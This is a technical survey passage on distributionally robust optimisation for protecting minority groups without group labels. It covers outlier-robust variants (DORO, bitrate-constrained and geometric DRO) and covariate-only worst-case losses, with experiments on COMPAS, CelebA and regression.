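A structured set needs categories, which many developers don't have. A company that runs a speech recogniser seldom knows its users' accents, and may not know which accents its product handles badly. For such cases, *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) proposed a joint set broad enough to contain every group above a chosen size, so developers don't have to specify the groups.

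### Covering every group above a minimum size

They study a service whose developers keep retraining it on data from its current users. In round t, group k has λₖ users, who suffer an expected loss Rₖ. A fraction ν(Rₖ) of them stay, where ν falls as the loss rises, and bₖ new users arrive:

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu\big(R_k(\theta^{(t)})\big) + b_k$$

Under average-loss training, a model that starts out fair can become unfair. Suppose two equally large groups have values −1 and 1, the model predicts one number for everyone under squared loss, and a fraction e^(−loss) of users stay. Predicting the mean, 0, gives both groups the same loss. But if one group gains a few users by chance, the mean moves toward that group, its loss falls, more of its users stay, and the mean moves further. Hashimoto and colleagues show that any such disturbance eventually leaves the groups unequal.

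Their remedy is to minimise the worst-case risk over a χ² ball. With the χ²-divergence as defined earlier, a ball of radius ½(1/α − 1)² contains the distribution of every group that makes up at least a share α of the users, so no such group can have an expected loss above the worst-case risk. This protection can last, because no group ever shrinks below α if all groups start above it, each group makes up at least that share of new arrivals, and the worst-case risk stays below a threshold that depends on ν. They concede that this condition is hard to verify in practice.

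The bound is tight when a group's members have similar losses, and loose when a group with low average loss has a long tail of high losses. The radius is also larger than necessary. A ball of radius ½(1/α − 1) already contains every subpopulation of share α. For α = 0.1, that radius is 4.5 instead of 40.5. The larger ball lets the adversary put all its weight on the worst 1.2% of examples.

They tested the method on text autocompletion, with 366,361 tweets in African-American and Standard American English. They had a thousand crowdworkers retype tweets with the help of the trained systems, then simulated the user dynamics from the workers' answers. For the African-American English tweets, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 0.7 to 0.85, but it did slightly worse on the Standard American English tweets. The workers copied tweets assigned to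 them, so the test measured how well the systems handled a dialect, not how its speakers would react.

The paper leaves one problem open. The adversary gives more weight to examples with high losses, and corrupted records also have high losses, so they "can easily resemble a minority group".

### Instability on real data, and a test of its cause

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, took up that problem after finding that robust training did poorly on realistic tasks. They used three datasets:

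- COMPAS has 5,049 training records of defendants, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years.
- CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of faces, and the task is to recognise blond hair.
- CivilComments-Wilds has 269,038 online comments, and the task is to detect toxic ones.

Worst-case accuracy here means the lowest accuracy over a list of overlapping groups, such as men with blond hair or toxic comments that mention Muslims. The training algorithms did not use information about which groups each example belonged to.

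On CelebA, the average accuracy of a model trained with CVaR had a standard deviation of 11.5 points across epochs (passes through the data), compared with 0.7 for ordinary training. The standard deviation of worst-case accuracy was 21.5 points with CVaR and 8.6 with ordinary training. Stopping one epoch earlier or later could therefore produce a model with very different accuracy.

Zhai and colleagues used COMPAS to test the effect of outliers. On the original records, both CVaR and χ² training were less accurate than ordinary training, and their accuracy jumped up and down while their loss fell steadily. The researchers then trained an ordinary model and removed the 200 records with the highest loss, five times in all, leaving 4,049 records. On these, robust training was accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, ordinary training got only slightly worse,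 while the robust methods became inaccurate and unstable again.

The flipping experiment is the stronger evidence because the experimenters know which labels are wrong. The thousand records they removed may not have been errors. A defendant's file does not determine whether he reoffends, and the ordinary model was right only 69% of the time, so many of these people had probably behaved unexpectedly. Ordinary label noise could also explain the instability. With α = 0.5, the value Zhai and colleagues chose for COMPAS, an error rate of 31% becomes a worst-case error of 62%. The safest forecast is then a probability near one half, so decisions flip easily, as they probably did on the "blood" dataset.

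### Discarding the highest losses first

DORO, short for distributional and outlier robust optimisation, assumes Huber's contamination model, with a share ε of the training data corrupted. Before the adversary moves, the learner may discard that share:

$$\min_\theta\ \min_{P'}\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal U(P')}\ \mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta;x,y)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad P_{\text{train}} = (1-\varepsilon)P' + \varepsilon \tilde P'$$

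For a fixed θ, the best P′ leaves out the examples with the highest loss. In every batch, the algorithm therefore computes the losses, sorts them, drops the fraction ε with the highest losses, applies the CVaR or χ² objective to the rest and takes a gradient step. With 400 photographs in a batch, ε = 0.005 and α = 0.2, it drops two photographs and trains on the 80 with the highest losses among the other 398. The algorithm chooses again in each batch, so it never permanently removes a photograph from the dataset.

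The table gives average accuracy followed by worst-case accuracy, in per cent.

| Training method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments-Wilds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.3 / 68.8 | 95.0 / 53.9 | 92.0 / 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.5 / 68.2 | 82.8 / 66.4 | 89.1 / 63.9 |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.4 / 69.1 | 92.9 / 72.2 | 90.5 / 68.0 |
| χ² | 67.9 / 67.3 | 83.9 / 67.8 | 90.1 / 65.6 |
| χ² with DORO | 69.6 / 69.2 | 82.2 / 68.3 | 90.1 / 67.2 |

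DORO, which discards outliers, gave its clearest gain with CVaR on CelebA. Plain CVaR raised worst-case accuracy by 12 points over ordinary training but lowered average accuracy by 12 points. Adding DORO raised worst-case accuracy by almost six more points and recovered most of the lost average accuracy. With the χ² ball on CelebA, DORO barely changed worst-case accuracy and slightly lowered average accuracy, but it made training steadier. On COMPAS, all the methods were within two points of each other.

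These results depend on group labels, which Zhai and colleagues used on the validation data to decide which epoch's model to keep. When they instead kept the model with the highest average validation accuracy, the worst-group accuracy of CVaR with DORO on CelebA fell from 72.2% to 45.4%, while ordinary training scored 45.8%. Choosing the model with the lowest CVaR or the lowest DORO objective gave even worse results. The theorem of Hu and colleagues explains part of the difficulty, since it shows that worst-case error over unlabelled subpopulations ranks models in the same order as average error. Zhai and colleagues leave open the question of how to choose a model without group labels.

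### Rare examples and wrong labels

You can nearly always tell from a photograph of a face whether the hair is blond. If all the labels in CelebA were right, a single model could therefore in principle meet the objective of doing well on every subpopulation. This no longer holds when some labels are wrong, because a CVaR adversary can select the mislabeled examples individually. It could not do so if it had to average over the label noise at each input.

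The damage depends on the ratio of ε to α. Blond men make up 1,387 of the training photographs, or 0.85%, so a subpopulation set covers them only if α is at most 0.0085. Zhai and colleagues guess that about 0.5% of CelebA is noise. If that noise consists of wrong labels, the adversary can pick a subpopulation of that size in which 59% of the labels are wrong, and even a perfect classifier has a worst-case error of 59%. At α = 0.2, at most 2.5% of the labels are wrong, which is tolerable, but the worst-case risk no longer bounds the loss on blond men. In the experiments, the best values of α on CelebA were between 0.1 and 0.25, so any benefit to blond men came without the guarantee that motivated robust training.

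Discarding the examples with the highest losses reduces the effect of wrong labels, but the loss does not show which examples are mislabelled. As Zhai and colleagues increased ε, the fraction of examples discarded, on CelebA, worst-case accuracy rose to a peak at 0.005 and then fell. They take the peak as a sign of the true noise level, but it may also reflect the size of the minority group, blond men. An average batch of 400 photographs contains only three or four blond men, and at ε = 0.01 the algorithm drops four photographs from each batch, so it could discard all of them.

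A discarded example contributes nothing to the gradient, which is the intended effect if its label is wrong. But if the example is a correctly labeled photo of a blond man that the model misclassifies, the model does not learn from it, its loss stays high, and the algorithm will probably discard it again on the next pass. This resembles the feedback in Hashimoto and colleagues' service, where minority users leave on their own, except that here the training algorithm removes the minority.

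Zhai and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the problem entirely. In a numerical version of their construction, the learner chooses between two models. The first has a loss of 10 on 1% of the training examples and 0 on the rest, and the second has a loss of 0.5 on every example. At α = 0.1, the first model's CVaR on clean data is 1 if the 1% are genuine and 0 if they are corrupt, while the second model's is 0.5 in both cases. The training data are the same either way, so whichever model the learner picks, its CVaR is 0.5 higher than necessary in one of the two cases.

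They also prove that DORO's excess CVaR shrinks at the best possible rate as ε falls, and they describe this as a positive answer to the open question. The result is weaker for small groups. Their bound on the worst group's loss is at least 3σ√(ε/(1 − ε))/α, where σ² bounds the mean squared loss on clean data. But any group that makes up a fraction α of the data has an expected loss of at most σ/√α, whatever the training method. With ε = 0.005, their bound is tighter than this only for groups above about 4.5% of the data, more than five times the share of blond men.

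Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, found the same confusion in methods that amplify rare examples and in defences that remove suspicious ones. One method they tested, Just Train Twice, trains a model, gives extra weight to the examples it misclassified, and trains again. Poisoned examples are ones an attacker plants to teach a model unwanted behaviour. When these were added to a set of bird photographs, Just Train Twice selected for extra weight about 95% of the smallest genuine group, at least 98% of the poisoned examples and only 5% of the large groups. In one case, amplifying the poison raised the attack's success rate from 0% to over 97%. A defence that removes outliers cut out minority examples along with the poison, which lowered worst-group accuracy from 55% to 41%. Combining the two approaches did not solve the problem, because a strict defence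 removed the minority before the other method could amplify it, and a lenient one left enough poison to amplify.

### Restricting which examples can gain weight together

If the loss cannot separate the two kinds of example, the adversary needs a restriction based on something else. Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Bitrate-Constrained DRO*, assume that a real minority is easy to describe, for instance "waterbirds photographed on land", whereas randomly mislabelled examples have no feature in common. They therefore make the adversary choose its weights with a simple function w of the input and label:

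$$\min_{\theta,\eta}\ \max_{w\in\mathcal W(\gamma)}\ \eta + \frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E_P\big[w(x,y)\,(\ell(\theta;x,y)-\eta)\big]$$

If w could be any function with values between 0 and 1, the adversary would set it to 1 wherever the loss exceeds η and to 0 elsewhere, and the formula would be ordinary CVaR. The class 𝒲(γ) contains only functions that can be described in a limited number of bits, given a prior fixed in advance. In practice, w is a small network or a single linear layer that takes the label and the main model's final features as input. It lacks the capacity to memorise scattered errors, so it can't single them out.

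On CelebA, this raised worst-group accuracy to 80.9%, compared with 64.7% for CVaR and 46.9% for ordinary training. Just Train Twice did about as well as this method, at 81.3%, but fell far behind when the experimenters added random label noise. A method given the group of every training example reached 88.4%. Setlur and colleagues used a larger network than Zhai and colleagues, so their figures are not directly comparable.

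The assumption fails if the errors are easy to describe. If annotators mislabel blond men in particular, a simple function can find those errors, and the adversary will give them more weight. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that if the adversary can separate the mislabelled points, the model will memorise noise. The restriction also did not clearly help on satellite images from later years or tumour slides from new hospitals, where accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training.

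Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Data Geometry*, restrict the adversary by similarity instead. In an f-divergence ball, moving weight between two examples costs the same however different they are, so a great deal of weight can collect on one isolated bad record. Liu and colleagues join each example to its k nearest neighbours and let weight flow only along these links. If pᵢ is the weight of example i, it changes as

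$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = \sum_{j\sim i} a_{ij}\kappa_{ij}(\ell_i-\ell_j) \;+\; \beta\sum_{j\sim i} a_{ij}\kappa_{ij}(\log p_j-\log p_i)$$

Here j ∼ i means that examples i and j are neighbours, aᵢⱼ is the strength of their link, and κᵢⱼ is the current weight of whichever example is losing weight. The first sum moves weight toward examples with higher losses, and the second evens it out between neighbours. The number of steps limits how far the weights can move. A mislabelled example surrounded by well-fitted ones can gain weight only from its neighbours, and the second sum returns some of that weight to them.

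In one simulation, an irrelevant attribute agreed with the label in 85% of the training data and never in the test data, and 4% of the training labels were flipped. Liu and colleagues report 70.3% test accuracy for the geometric method, against 55.4% for a χ² ball, 26.9% for a KL ball and 15.2% for ordinary training. Most of this lead comes from handling the shift rather than resisting noise. Without the flipped labels, the three robust methods scored 76.7%, 64.4% and 34.0%, so the noise lowered their accuracy by about 6, 9 and 7 points. On a second test set, where the attribute was unrelated to the label, the noise lowered accuracy by less than one point for the geometric method and by almost seven for the χ² ball.

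The graph has to suit the data. If no link joins a minority to the rest of the data, weight can move within the minority, but its total share cannot grow. With too many links, the geometry stops mattering, and Liu and colleagues prove that the uncertainty set becomes a KL ball when the graph is fully connected and distance is unlimited. In a regression task with a 5% minority, the minority's error was about 0.5 with 5 or 20 neighbours and 0.67 with 100, close to the KL ball's 0.71.

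### Recent work with noisy labels

The problem is still under study. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) addresses it for models that predict the time until an event, and describes f-divergence sets as inherently vulnerable to outliers. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) gives a more optimistic view of selecting examples by their loss. It argues that minority examples have consistently high losses while the losses of mislabelled examples are erratic, so mislabelled examples should not dominate the selection across epochs. With 10% and 20% of the labels in the CIFAR-10 image dataset randomly flipped, giving more weight to high-loss examples worked better than giving it to random ones. However, random flips favour this argument, because a consistent labelling mistake would produce consistent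 losses.

Other researchers return to using group labels. In *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that, for a single neuron with known groups, an efficient algorithm can come within a constant factor of the best worst-group loss under arbitrary label noise. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) uses a small set of examples with reliable class and group labels to weight the others. Flipping up to 40% of the other labels lowered worst-group accuracy only slightly, and nearly all the mislabelled minority examples received weights close to zero.

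In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) also start from a small, clean validation set with group labels, but they ignore the loss. They use the set to build a reference distribution in which minorities have a large share, then give each training example more weight the better it matches the reference examples of its own class. Their hardest test concentrates the label errors in the minority groups. An earlier method that corrects labels using neighbouring examples deteriorates badly in this test, even at a moderate overall noise level, because many of a minority example's neighbours may also be mislabelled. Jo and colleagues' weights remain effective because the clean validation set includes correctly labelled members of each minority.

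## Letting only the inputs shift: worst-case covariate mixtures

*Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) introduces a training method in which the adversary can reweight only the inputs, and so cannot select examples by their labels. Like training over the broad subpopulation sets, this method is meant to protect every group above a minimum size without using group labels.

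### The worst case over inputs

Their uncertainty set is the covariate-only version of the subpopulation set, with minimum share α₀:

$$\mathcal U_{X} = \Big\{Q(x)\,P(y\mid x) \;:\; \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)} \le \frac{1}{\alpha_0}\Big\}$$

For a given model, let R(x) = E[ℓ(θ; x, y) | x] be the conditional risk, which is the model's loss at x averaged over the labels that x can have. The adversary chooses weights r(x) = Q(x)/P(x) that lie between 0 and 1/α₀ and average 1. For any number η,

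$$\mathbb E_P[r(x)R(x)] = \eta + \mathbb E_P\big[r(x)(R(x)-\eta)\big] \le \eta + \frac1{\alpha_0}\mathbb E_P\big[(R(x)-\eta)_+\big]$$

The equality holds because the weights average 1. The inequality drops the negative terms and gives the positive ones the largest weight allowed. The adversary attains the bound when η is the threshold that only the worst share α₀ of inputs exceed, by giving those inputs weight 1/α₀ and the rest zero. The worst-case risk is therefore

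$$\inf_\eta\Big\{\eta + \frac1{\alpha_0}\mathbb E_P\big[(R(x)-\eta)_+\big]\Big\}$$

This is the CVaR of the conditional risk. The worst-case risk over the joint subpopulation set has the same formula, with the raw loss ℓ in place of R(x). It is never smaller, because a joint adversary can also apply any reweighting of the inputs. Any gap between the two comes from label noise. By Jensen's inequality, the average of (ℓ − η)₊ over the labels at x is at least (R(x) − η)₊, and it is strictly larger wherever noise can put the loss on either side of η. If x determines y, then ℓ equals R(x) and the two values agree. If every input has the same 10% label noise and the same forecast, R(x) is constant, and the covariate-only worst case equals the average loss, however small α₀ is.

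Developers can restrict the adversary further by letting only some of the inputs shift. Duchi and colleagues give the example of image collections that come mostly from the United States and western Europe. If x is only the location and y is the image together with its label, the adversary can change how often each location occurs but not what the photographs from each location look like.

### A line that cannot fit both groups

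In their one-dimensional example, 85% of inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the other 15% are uniform between −1 and 0. The label is |x|, with standard normal noise added for the positive inputs only. The model is a line through the origin, ŷ = θx, and the loss is the absolute error. The best slope is 1 for the majority and −1 for the minority, so no single θ is best for both.

The line θ = 1 has an average loss of 1 on the minority and √(2/π), or about 0.80, on the majority, where all of the loss comes from noise. Duchi and colleagues present this line as the result of average-loss training. With noise of this size, the slope that minimises average loss is about 0.67, so ordinary training fits the minority better than they suggest. The table gives the losses for four slopes, calculated from the stated distribution with α₀ = 0.15.

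| Slope θ | Minority loss | Majority loss | Worst case, covariate-only set | Worst case, joint set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.16 | 1.89 |
| 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.04 | 1.87 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.92 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 1.11 | 2.09 |

At θ = 1, the covariate-only adversary puts 60% of its weight on the minority, at the inputs where the line is furthest off. The joint adversary puts about three quarters of its weight on the majority, on examples with large noise. No line can predict that noise, so training cannot reduce most of the joint value.

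The two sets also lead to different lines. The covariate-only objective is lowest near θ = 0.4, where the minority's loss is 0.70, down from 0.83 under ordinary training, and the majority's is 0.03 higher. The joint objective is lowest near θ = 0.73, where the minority's loss is about 0.87. Joint robust training is therefore slightly worse for the minority than ordinary training in this example, because most of the examples the adversary selects belong to the majority.

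### Estimating the loss at each input

The joint objective can be computed from the observed losses alone, but the covariate-only objective requires R(x), the average loss over the labels possible at x. The developer usually has too few labels at any given x to estimate that average directly. A hospital, for example, sees one outcome for each patient, not the outcomes of a thousand patients with the same record.

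Practitioners can sometimes collect several labels per input, for instance by asking several annotators to rate the same sentence. Duchi and colleagues show that, with n inputs, m labels per input and bounded losses, averaging the losses at each input estimates a given model's worst-case risk with an error of order n^(−1/2) + m^(−1/2). Both n and m have to grow for this error to vanish, so a million inputs with three labels each would still leave a large error. With one label per input, the estimate is exactly the joint objective.

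Without repeated labels, the method assumes that R(x) is smooth, meaning that similar inputs have similar expected losses. It starts from the identity

$$\mathbb E\big[(R(x)-\eta)_+\big] = \sup_{h:\,0\le h(x)\le1}\ \mathbb E\big[h(x)\,(\ell(\theta;x,y)-\eta)\big]$$

where h(x) says how much of each input the adversary selects. The right-hand side contains only observed losses. But if every x in the sample is different, an unrestricted h can again select single noisy examples, which brings back the joint objective. Duchi and colleagues therefore allow only functions h that change gradually with x. Bitrate-constrained training, described in the previous section, limits the adversary in a similar way, but there the weights may also depend on the label.

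They tried three classes of functions on simulated data. A reproducing-kernel class coped best with many dimensions but did worse overall than two classes of Hölder-continuous functions, whose changes are limited by the distance between inputs. One of these two also bounds the average size of h instead of its maximum, and only this class still gave reasonable models when the experimenters trained for a worst group of 15% and tested on the worst 5%. In its usual setting, training minimises the following expression, divided by α₀ and with η added, over θ, η and non-negative numbers Bᵢⱼ:

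$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i}\Big(\ell_i-\frac1n\sum_j(B_{ij}-B_{ji})-\eta\Big)_+^2}\;+\;\frac{L}{\varepsilon n^2}\sum_{i,j}\|x_i-x_j\|\,B_{ij}$$

The full version also sets a small minimum for this quantity. Bᵢⱼ is the amount of loss moved from example i to example j, with a penalty proportional to the distance between them. If a single example has a high loss and its neighbours have low ones, the loss can be spread out with little penalty, and the example stops mattering. If a whole region has high losses, the nearest low-loss examples are far away, so the losses remain in the objective. Developers tune the ratio L/ε as one number. When it is zero, moving loss carries no penalty and the method becomes ordinary training. As it goes to infinity, no loss moves and the method becomes joint robust training.

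The problem is convex whenever the loss is convex in θ, but B has n² entries, or 100 million for 10,000 examples. The statistical guarantee is also weak in high dimensions. With d input variables, the proven bound on excess worst-case risk shrinks as n^(−1/(d+1)), so with ten variables, halving it takes about 2,000 times as much data. There is a better one-sided guarantee that the estimated objective is an upper bound on the worst-case risk, up to an error of order n^(−1/4) in any dimension. With limited data, the method is therefore more likely to overestimate the worst-case risk than to underestimate it.

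### Simulations and three real datasets

The main simulation added irrelevant inputs to the one-dimensional example, for up to 50 dimensions. Duchi and colleagues trained for a worst group of 30% and measured the loss on the worst 5%. With 1 or 10 dimensions, the covariate-only method was substantially better than ordinary and joint robust training from about 500 examples. With 50 dimensions, it did worse than joint training only at 100 examples, and did better than both alternatives above 1,000. When they varied the size of the test group, the covariate-only method's loss was at most 1.2 times that of an oracle model that minimises the larger of the two groups' losses.

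These results are much better than the n^(−1/(d+1)) rate suggests, but the experimenters tuned L/ε on 1,000 held-out examples with 100 repeated labels each. A developer may not have repeated labels, and the smoothness assumption is supposed to make them unnecessary. Still, the method beat joint training over several orders of magnitude of L/ε, so the tuning need not be precise.

The first task with real data was to predict how similar people judge two words to be, on a scale from 0 to 10. Each pair had 13 human ratings, and the training set held 1,989 individual ratings. The model was a quadratic function of the difference between the two words' vectors. All methods had a low average error, but on about 5% of the test set, ordinary training did little better than random prediction. Joint training cut the error on the worst pairs by nearly half, and covariate-only training cut it further.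 The covariate-shift assumption is safest on a task like this, because annotators produce the labels from the inputs. The researchers scored predictions against the average rating for each pair, so disagreement between annotators did not count as error.

The second task was to predict wine quality from chemical measurements, with 1,500 red wines for training and white wines for testing. Covariate-only training had lower loss than both alternatives for every size of worst group, including the whole test set, with L/ε anywhere from 0.1 to 300. The data had no repeated ratings, so the researchers scored the models by the joint worst-case loss, which if anything favours joint training. The method's guarantee does not explain covariate-only training's advantage, because white wines are not a subpopulation of red wines and the relationship between chemistry and quality may differ between the two.

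The third task was to predict reoffending from the COMPAS records, using linear classifiers and 100 random train-test splits. For each of seven attributes, the researchers divided the test set into people with and without it and recorded the higher of the two error rates. The table gives that rate for ordinary training and the change in percentage points under the other methods. The joint set with p = 1 is the CVaR set, and p = 2 gives a larger set that matches the squared losses in the new method.

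| Attribute | Ordinary training | Joint set, p = 1 | Joint set, p = 2 | Covariate-only, L = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 37.7% | +5.8 | +10.0 | −1.1 |
| Young | 44.6% | +1.2 | +4.0 | +0.4 |
| Black | 37.7% | +5.2 | +9.7 | −1.4 |
| Hispanic | 37.5% | +7.4 | +9.6 | −2.1 |
| Other race | 37.9% | +6.6 | +10.9 | −2.6 |
| Female | 37.5% | +5.9 | +9.2 | −1.9 |
| Misdemeanor | 37.6% | +5.1 | +9.0 | −1.8 |

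Covariate-only training improved the worse-off group on six of the seven splits, by one to three points, with error margins of about one point. It didn't help on the split with the highest error, between young people and everyone else. (The paper's text reports its largest gain, 3%, for age, which doesn't match its table.) The joint sets had a clearer effect, raising the error on every split, by as much as 11 points. Label noise is a likely cause, as in the earlier COMPAS experiments.

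### When a hidden variable affects the labels

The reoffending task is also where the covariate-shift assumption is least plausible. Income and place of residence may affect whether someone reoffends, and both may vary with race, but neither is in the records.

Duchi and colleagues handle this by adding a hidden variable c. The adversary may reweight pairs (x, c), while P(y | x, c) stays the same. They assume that knowing c would never change the model's expected loss at an input by more than δ:

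$$\big|\,\mathbb E[\ell\mid x,c]-\mathbb E[\ell\mid x]\,\big|\le\delta$$

For any distribution over (x, c) that the adversary picks, the marginal over x lies in the covariate-only set, and replacing E[ℓ | x, c] with E[ℓ | x] changes the expected loss by at most δ. The true worst-case loss is therefore at most δ above the covariate-only worst case. A developer who believes that hidden variables have little effect on the loss can keep the covariate-only guarantee and add a small margin.

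Their training method changes the objective by adding a fixed penalty, proportional to δ, for each unit of loss moved between examples, however close they are. At δ = 0, this is the covariate-only method. As δ grows, the penalty becomes too large to move loss even between near neighbours, whose losses may differ because of c rather than noise. In the limit, no loss moves and the method becomes joint robust training. Intermediate values of δ therefore give a compromise between the two sets. Developers cannot determine the right δ from the data because c is unobserved, so the method works best as a sensitivity analysis in which they try several values and see how much the model changes.

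To test it, the researchers replaced the majority's noise in the earlier simulation with a hidden variable between −1 and 1. They trained models with several values of δ and measured the worst-case loss at each value of the hidden variable. Roughly as expected, the best δ was larger when the hidden variable had a stronger effect. The adjusted method did better than both ordinary and joint training. The simulation doesn't show how a developer would find the right setting without knowing c.

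### Why a good enough model has nothing to gain

The Bayes predictor, f\*, is optimal on every distribution in a covariate-only set, and the proof takes one line. For any other predictor f and every input distribution Q,

$$\mathbb E_Q[\ell(f)] = \int Q(x)\,\mathbb E[\ell(f(x),y)\mid x]\,dx \;\ge\; \int Q(x)\,\mathbb E[\ell(f^*(x),y)\mid x]\,dx = \mathbb E_Q[\ell(f^*)]$$

The inequality holds at each x, so the weights Q(x) make no difference. *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024), from a course on learning from several data sources, shows that with log loss, the gap at each x is the KL divergence between the true label distribution and the forecast. Since f\* has the lowest loss under every Q, it also has the lowest worst-case risk. Ordinary training finds f\* if the model class contains it and there is enough data, and no robust method can then do better on any distribution in the set. Robust training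 may produce a worse predictor, because a predictor can tie with f\* on the worst inputs and be less accurate on easier ones.

In the one-dimensional example, suppose the developer replaces the input x with |x|. The line ŷ = |x| has zero loss on the minority and 0.80 on the majority, so the covariate-only worst case falls to 0.80. The best robustly trained line through the origin reached only 1.00. One better feature, with no adversary, improves the worst case far more than robust training does. The joint worst case falls only from 1.86 to 1.81, because the joint adversary can still select noise even when the predictor is perfect.

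Any benefit of covariate-only training must therefore come from a limited model or limited data. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, made this distinction for an easier problem, in which the new input distribution is known and the developer can weight each training example by Q(x)/P(x). He showed that in large samples these weights are optimal if the model class is wrong, and equal weights are optimal if it is right. In moderate samples, the best weights lie in between. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) uses intermediate weights of this kind, raising the ratio to a power between 0 and 1 to shrink the extreme weights.

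*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) extends the result for correct models from large samples to finite ones, and from weighting schemes to all algorithms. It proves that, for a wide range of parametric models that contain the true P(y | x), no algorithm can improve on unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor once the sample is large enough. This limit holds even for an algorithm that knows the target distribution, so it also applies to a robust method that has to guess it.

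A shift still makes the problem harder. In their linear regression example, the training inputs have d independent standard normal coordinates, and the new inputs have mean a and variance σ² in each coordinate. The excess loss is then of order

$$\frac{\|a\|^2+\sigma^2 d}{n}$$

With ten coordinates and σ = 1, moving the mean by a distance of 10 raises the numerator from 10 to 110, so the developer needs about eleven times as much data for the same accuracy. Neither weighting nor an adversary can remove the need for this extra data.

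Researchers disagree about how often models are correct enough for this to apply. Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are expressive enough to come close. Wen, Yu and Greiner (2014), in *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions*, take almost all models to be wrong on real data, and ask whether a particular model is wrong in a way that the expected shifts would expose. Ge and colleagues also cite a result that unweighted training can be suboptimal for kernel methods even if the model class contains the truth, because the class is too large for a finite sample to identify the true model. Zecchin, Kanagawa and colleagues (2023) nevertheless read recent work as indicating that weighting may be unnecessary for correctly specified nonparametric models.

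*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers a misspecified model class in which some model is still close to the truth at every input. Ordinary least squares can nevertheless do badly after a shift, because the error due to misspecification can grow in proportion to the density ratio between the test and training inputs. Large errors on inputs that were rare in training add little to the average training loss, but they add much more to the test loss once those inputs become common. The paper gives an algorithm, inspired by robust optimisation, that avoids this amplification under any covariate shift. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) instead computes importance weights from a reduced representation that keeps the relevant information in x. It proves that, under certain conditions, this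 gives a lower expected loss on the new distribution than weighting with all of x, even when the model is wrong.

Wen and colleagues turned the theory into a practical check. They train one model ordinarily and another against an adversary that can reweight inputs in smooth bumps, then compare the two models' worst-case losses. Suppose some model in the class is best under every reweighting the adversary can make. It is then also best on the training distribution, where it ties with the ordinary solution. The training distribution is a mixture of any small reweighting and the opposite one. Since the first model is never worse than the ordinary solution on either part, and the two tie on the mixture, they must tie on both parts. The ordinary solution is therefore just as good under every reweighting. If the two worst-case losses differ clearly, no model in the class is best under every reweighting,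 and correcting for the shift may help.

They first fitted straight lines to 500 simulated points. When the true relationship was a line, the robust and ordinary fits had nearly the same worst-case loss, even against a powerful adversary. When it was a cubic curve, the losses differed noticeably against a moderate adversary. They then tried linear models on eight UCI classification datasets, on fuel-economy data with cars from different cities, and on the survival times of 1,523 cancer patients. The difference in worst-case loss was statistically significant only for the fuel-economy data and a dataset on liver disorders. Weighting reduced the test loss on those two datasets, but on the others it brought no significant gain and sometimes increased the loss. When they switched to more flexible Gaussian-kernel models, no significant difference in worst-case loss remained on any dataset.

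In their experiments, Duchi and colleagues trained only linear and quadratic models, so their gains arose where the theory allows gains. They compared robust training with ordinary training of the same simple model, and did not test whether a richer model with ordinary training would have done as well. A developer whose linear model fails on some inputs should probably try a richer model first, and consider covariate-only training if there is too little data to fit one or if the model has to stay simple.

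### An overcautious decision

The assumption that P(y | x) stays fixed can also matter when the output is a decision instead of a prediction. *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization* (Cai, Jiang and Li, 2024) works through a Gaussian case. A decision-maker sees x, picks a number a between −1 and 1, and then incurs a loss of a·y. The best choice is a = −1 if y turns out positive and a = 1 if it turns out negative, while a = 0 always gives zero loss. The decision-maker wants to minimize the 80th percentile of the loss. In the training data, x is standard normal and y is x plus standard normal noise. Later, the mean of x moves from 0 to s, and the noise stays the same.

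If the decision-maker knows that only the inputs shift, they know that y given x is still normal with mean x and variance 1. The best rule is to act when the sign of y is at least 80% certain, which is when x is more than 0.84 from zero. With s = 2, the decision-maker abstains in 12% of cases, and that share falls toward zero as s grows because most inputs then lie far from zero.

The alternative is to guard against every Gaussian distribution whose mean for (x, y) lies within some radius of the training mean. The real shift moves both means by s, so the radius must be at least √2·s. A ball of that size also contains distributions in which the mean of x goes down while the mean of y goes up. In these, y given x is as much as 2s higher than before, and in others it is as much as 2s lower. For s = 2, the decision-maker can act only when x is more than 4.84 from zero, so it abstains in over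 99% of cases. The paper's formula underestimates how far y given x can move, but even with that formula the decision-maker abstains in 95% of cases. A larger real shift requires a larger ball, which makes the decision-maker more cautious even though the right decision is more obvious.

The comparison assumes perfect knowledge of the training distribution. The best rule at each x then does not depend on how common x is, so the decision-maker does not need to estimate the shift. With fitted models, estimating the shift becomes important again. In a simulation with four input variables, Cai, Jiang and Li built intervals meant to contain y 80% of the time. Intervals that ignored the shift contained it only 55% of the time. Weighting the training data, using a classifier that estimated Q(x)/P(x) from unlabelled new inputs, raised this to 81%. With eight variables, the intervals contained y 42%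 of the time without weighting and 83% with weighting.

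## Letting the labels be uncertain: classification under sample selection bias

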